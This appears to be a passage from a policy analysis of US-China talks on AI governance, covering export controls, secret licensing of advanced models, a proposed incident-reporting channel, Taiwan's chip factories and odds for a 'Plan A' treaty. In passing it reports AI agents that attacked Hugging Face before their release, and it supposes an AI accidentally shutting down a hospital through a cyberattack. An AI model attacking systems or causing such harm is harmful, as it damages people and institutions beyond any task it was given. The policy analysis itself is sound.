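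China has complained but has not walked away. A China Daily editorial of 12 November said the US was contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, saying the new rule violated what the two leaders had agreed. But on 24 November it extended its pause on restricting exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for products from chips to weapons. Xi has reasons to keep relations calm, including an important party congress in 2027.

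Washington could bargain with the controls. Friedman suggests relaxing them on certain conditions as part of a smaller deal. If the new rule blocks rented and smuggled compute, Washington will have more to offer, but Beijing will also have a stronger reason to build a chip industry that Washington can't control.

### Could each government control its own laboratories?

The US government has intervened more than Trump's speeches suggest. The Center for American Progress describes a secret system that amounts to licensing for the most advanced models, although the 2 June executive order behind it calls it voluntary. The administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6.

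This shows that Washington can delay a release, but not that it can stop a company from training a model, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so before their release. The American rules are also secret, so Beijing can't judge whether they are strict. Members of Congress and several organisations have demanded that the administration publish them. An Illinois law will require independent audits of the most advanced models, but only from January 2028.

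Before the September talks, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV said in a post that if the United States wanted to discuss rules, it should first prove that they worked on its own companies. It singled out Anthropic and asked for investigations and outside audits. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States already meets much of this demand, because state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI. That seems generous, since an investigation into one incident is much less than a system of regular audits.

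A treaty would need more than presidential pressure. Companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, courts hear constitutional challenges, and the Senate has to approve formal treaties. An informal promise to Xi might not last beyond Trump's term, which has two years left. Some members of Congress want to go further than Trump, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative who has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

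The Center for American Progress believes the Communist Party is confident it has China's laboratories under control. Friedman doubts outsiders could confirm this, because the Chinese system is not well suited to honest disclosure of military work or to limits on the party's discretion.

### Would the new channels work?

The incident channel is useful only if the governments know when to use it, but when they announced it, they did not say which incidents it would cover or what they would have to tell each other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to require its AI companies to report serious incidents to the government. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for passing the reports on, and would probably need technical staff to handle them.

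Triolo gives the example of an AI agent that breaks into websites or other internet resources in either country as an incident worth reporting. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and wants both leaders told quickly about anything that affects the control of nuclear weapons.

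The hospital case shows why the threshold matters. If an American AI accidentally shut down a hospital in Shanghai, a prompt explanation might keep China from treating it as an attack. But the American government would have to learn about the accident from a company that might prefer to hide it, and then admit it to a rival. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but that its survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

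The dialogue's place in the trade talks could also be a weakness. In May, Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua author, suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings to create a better atmosphere. Instead, the same officials handle AI risks, tariffs and market access. That gives the dialogue senior leadership and regular meetings, but a quarrel over chips could easily interrupt it. The current trade truce expires in January 2027.

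Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and Brookings also run a less official channel. They have held 14 rounds of talks between Chinese and American experts since October 2019 and published three reports on AI terminology. These experts can't commit their governments to anything, but they can work out definitions that officials could adopt later, and they could carry on if the official talks stopped.

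The new channel lets each government choose what to report, but an agreement on AGI would require each to let the other inspect for anything it had not reported.

### Would other chipmaking countries help?

There has been the least visible progress on bringing in other countries. The AI dialogue leaves out Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, although chip production depends on all of them. Friedman criticises *AI 2040* for claiming that worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy". He expects these countries to bargain for access to the technology, exemptions, security guarantees and a share of the profits.

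Taiwan is the hardest case because China claims it as its own territory. The United States would be reluctant to give Beijing any say over Taiwan's chip factories, and Beijing would not want to sign an agreement that treated Taiwan's government as an equal. If China took Taiwan by force, it might capture or destroy the factories, and either would disrupt an agreement that depends on counting new chips. A crisis there could end cooperation on AI even if both countries were complying with the agreement.

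American allies may also want to know what Washington is offering on their behalf. The Center for American Progress says the United States would want to consult them before considering any joint testing or regulation with China. China's foreign ministry, asked in September whether the bilateral dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide, said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

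Plan A's shutdown scheme also depends on a host country, because it requires American data centres in Mongolia. But Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build any data centres abroad, and announced penalties for those that try.

### How much further could the talks go?

McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. The November summit, a partial test of his view, produced a broader promise about military AI and some talk of guardrails, but did not require either country to change anything in its laboratories. So far he looks roughly right. But he also thinks the dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

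Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress proposed five results that would have gone further:

- An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns.
- A narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require both countries to slow down.
- A regular working group on pacing AI development.
- A declaration that both countries should publish their latest research on alignment and on controlling AI models.
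- A joint statement by Trump and Xi about the risk of losing control.

The two governments adopted the first and scheduled another meeting, though not specifically about pacing. The second may be the most promising of the rest, because it builds on a Chinese idea. In its post, CCTV asked for a distinction between genuine security threats and mere technological competition, and China has also suggested jointly testing, and possibly regulating, capabilities that could cause serious harm. If both countries agreed on even one such capability, they could start testing for it together before settling who should lead in AI.

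Publishing alignment research might not require an agreement. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States could benefit from publishing its own even if China did not, because Chinese companies might use it to make the models they release safer.

Friedman would also start small. Besides hotlines and human control of nuclear weapons, he suggests that the two countries notify each other of certain activities, allow limited access to declared civilian data centres, and run common tests for catastrophic capabilities. Either country could reverse these concessions if the other cheated, and domestic laws would help the concessions survive a change of leader. He sees Plan A as a distant possibility at the end of this process. His approach fits the politics of 2026 much better than Plan A does, but it could take many years, and AGI may arrive before then.

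Friedman reports that individual members of the Plan A team give the plan a 3–15% chance of happening, and that their analysis puts the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. If the second figure applies whenever governments adopt the plan, the chance that they adopt it and it lasts ten years without serious impairment is only about 2–8%. A less ambitious agreement is presumably more likely. These estimates predate the September talks, and the two governments have since gained a hotline but fallen out further over chips.
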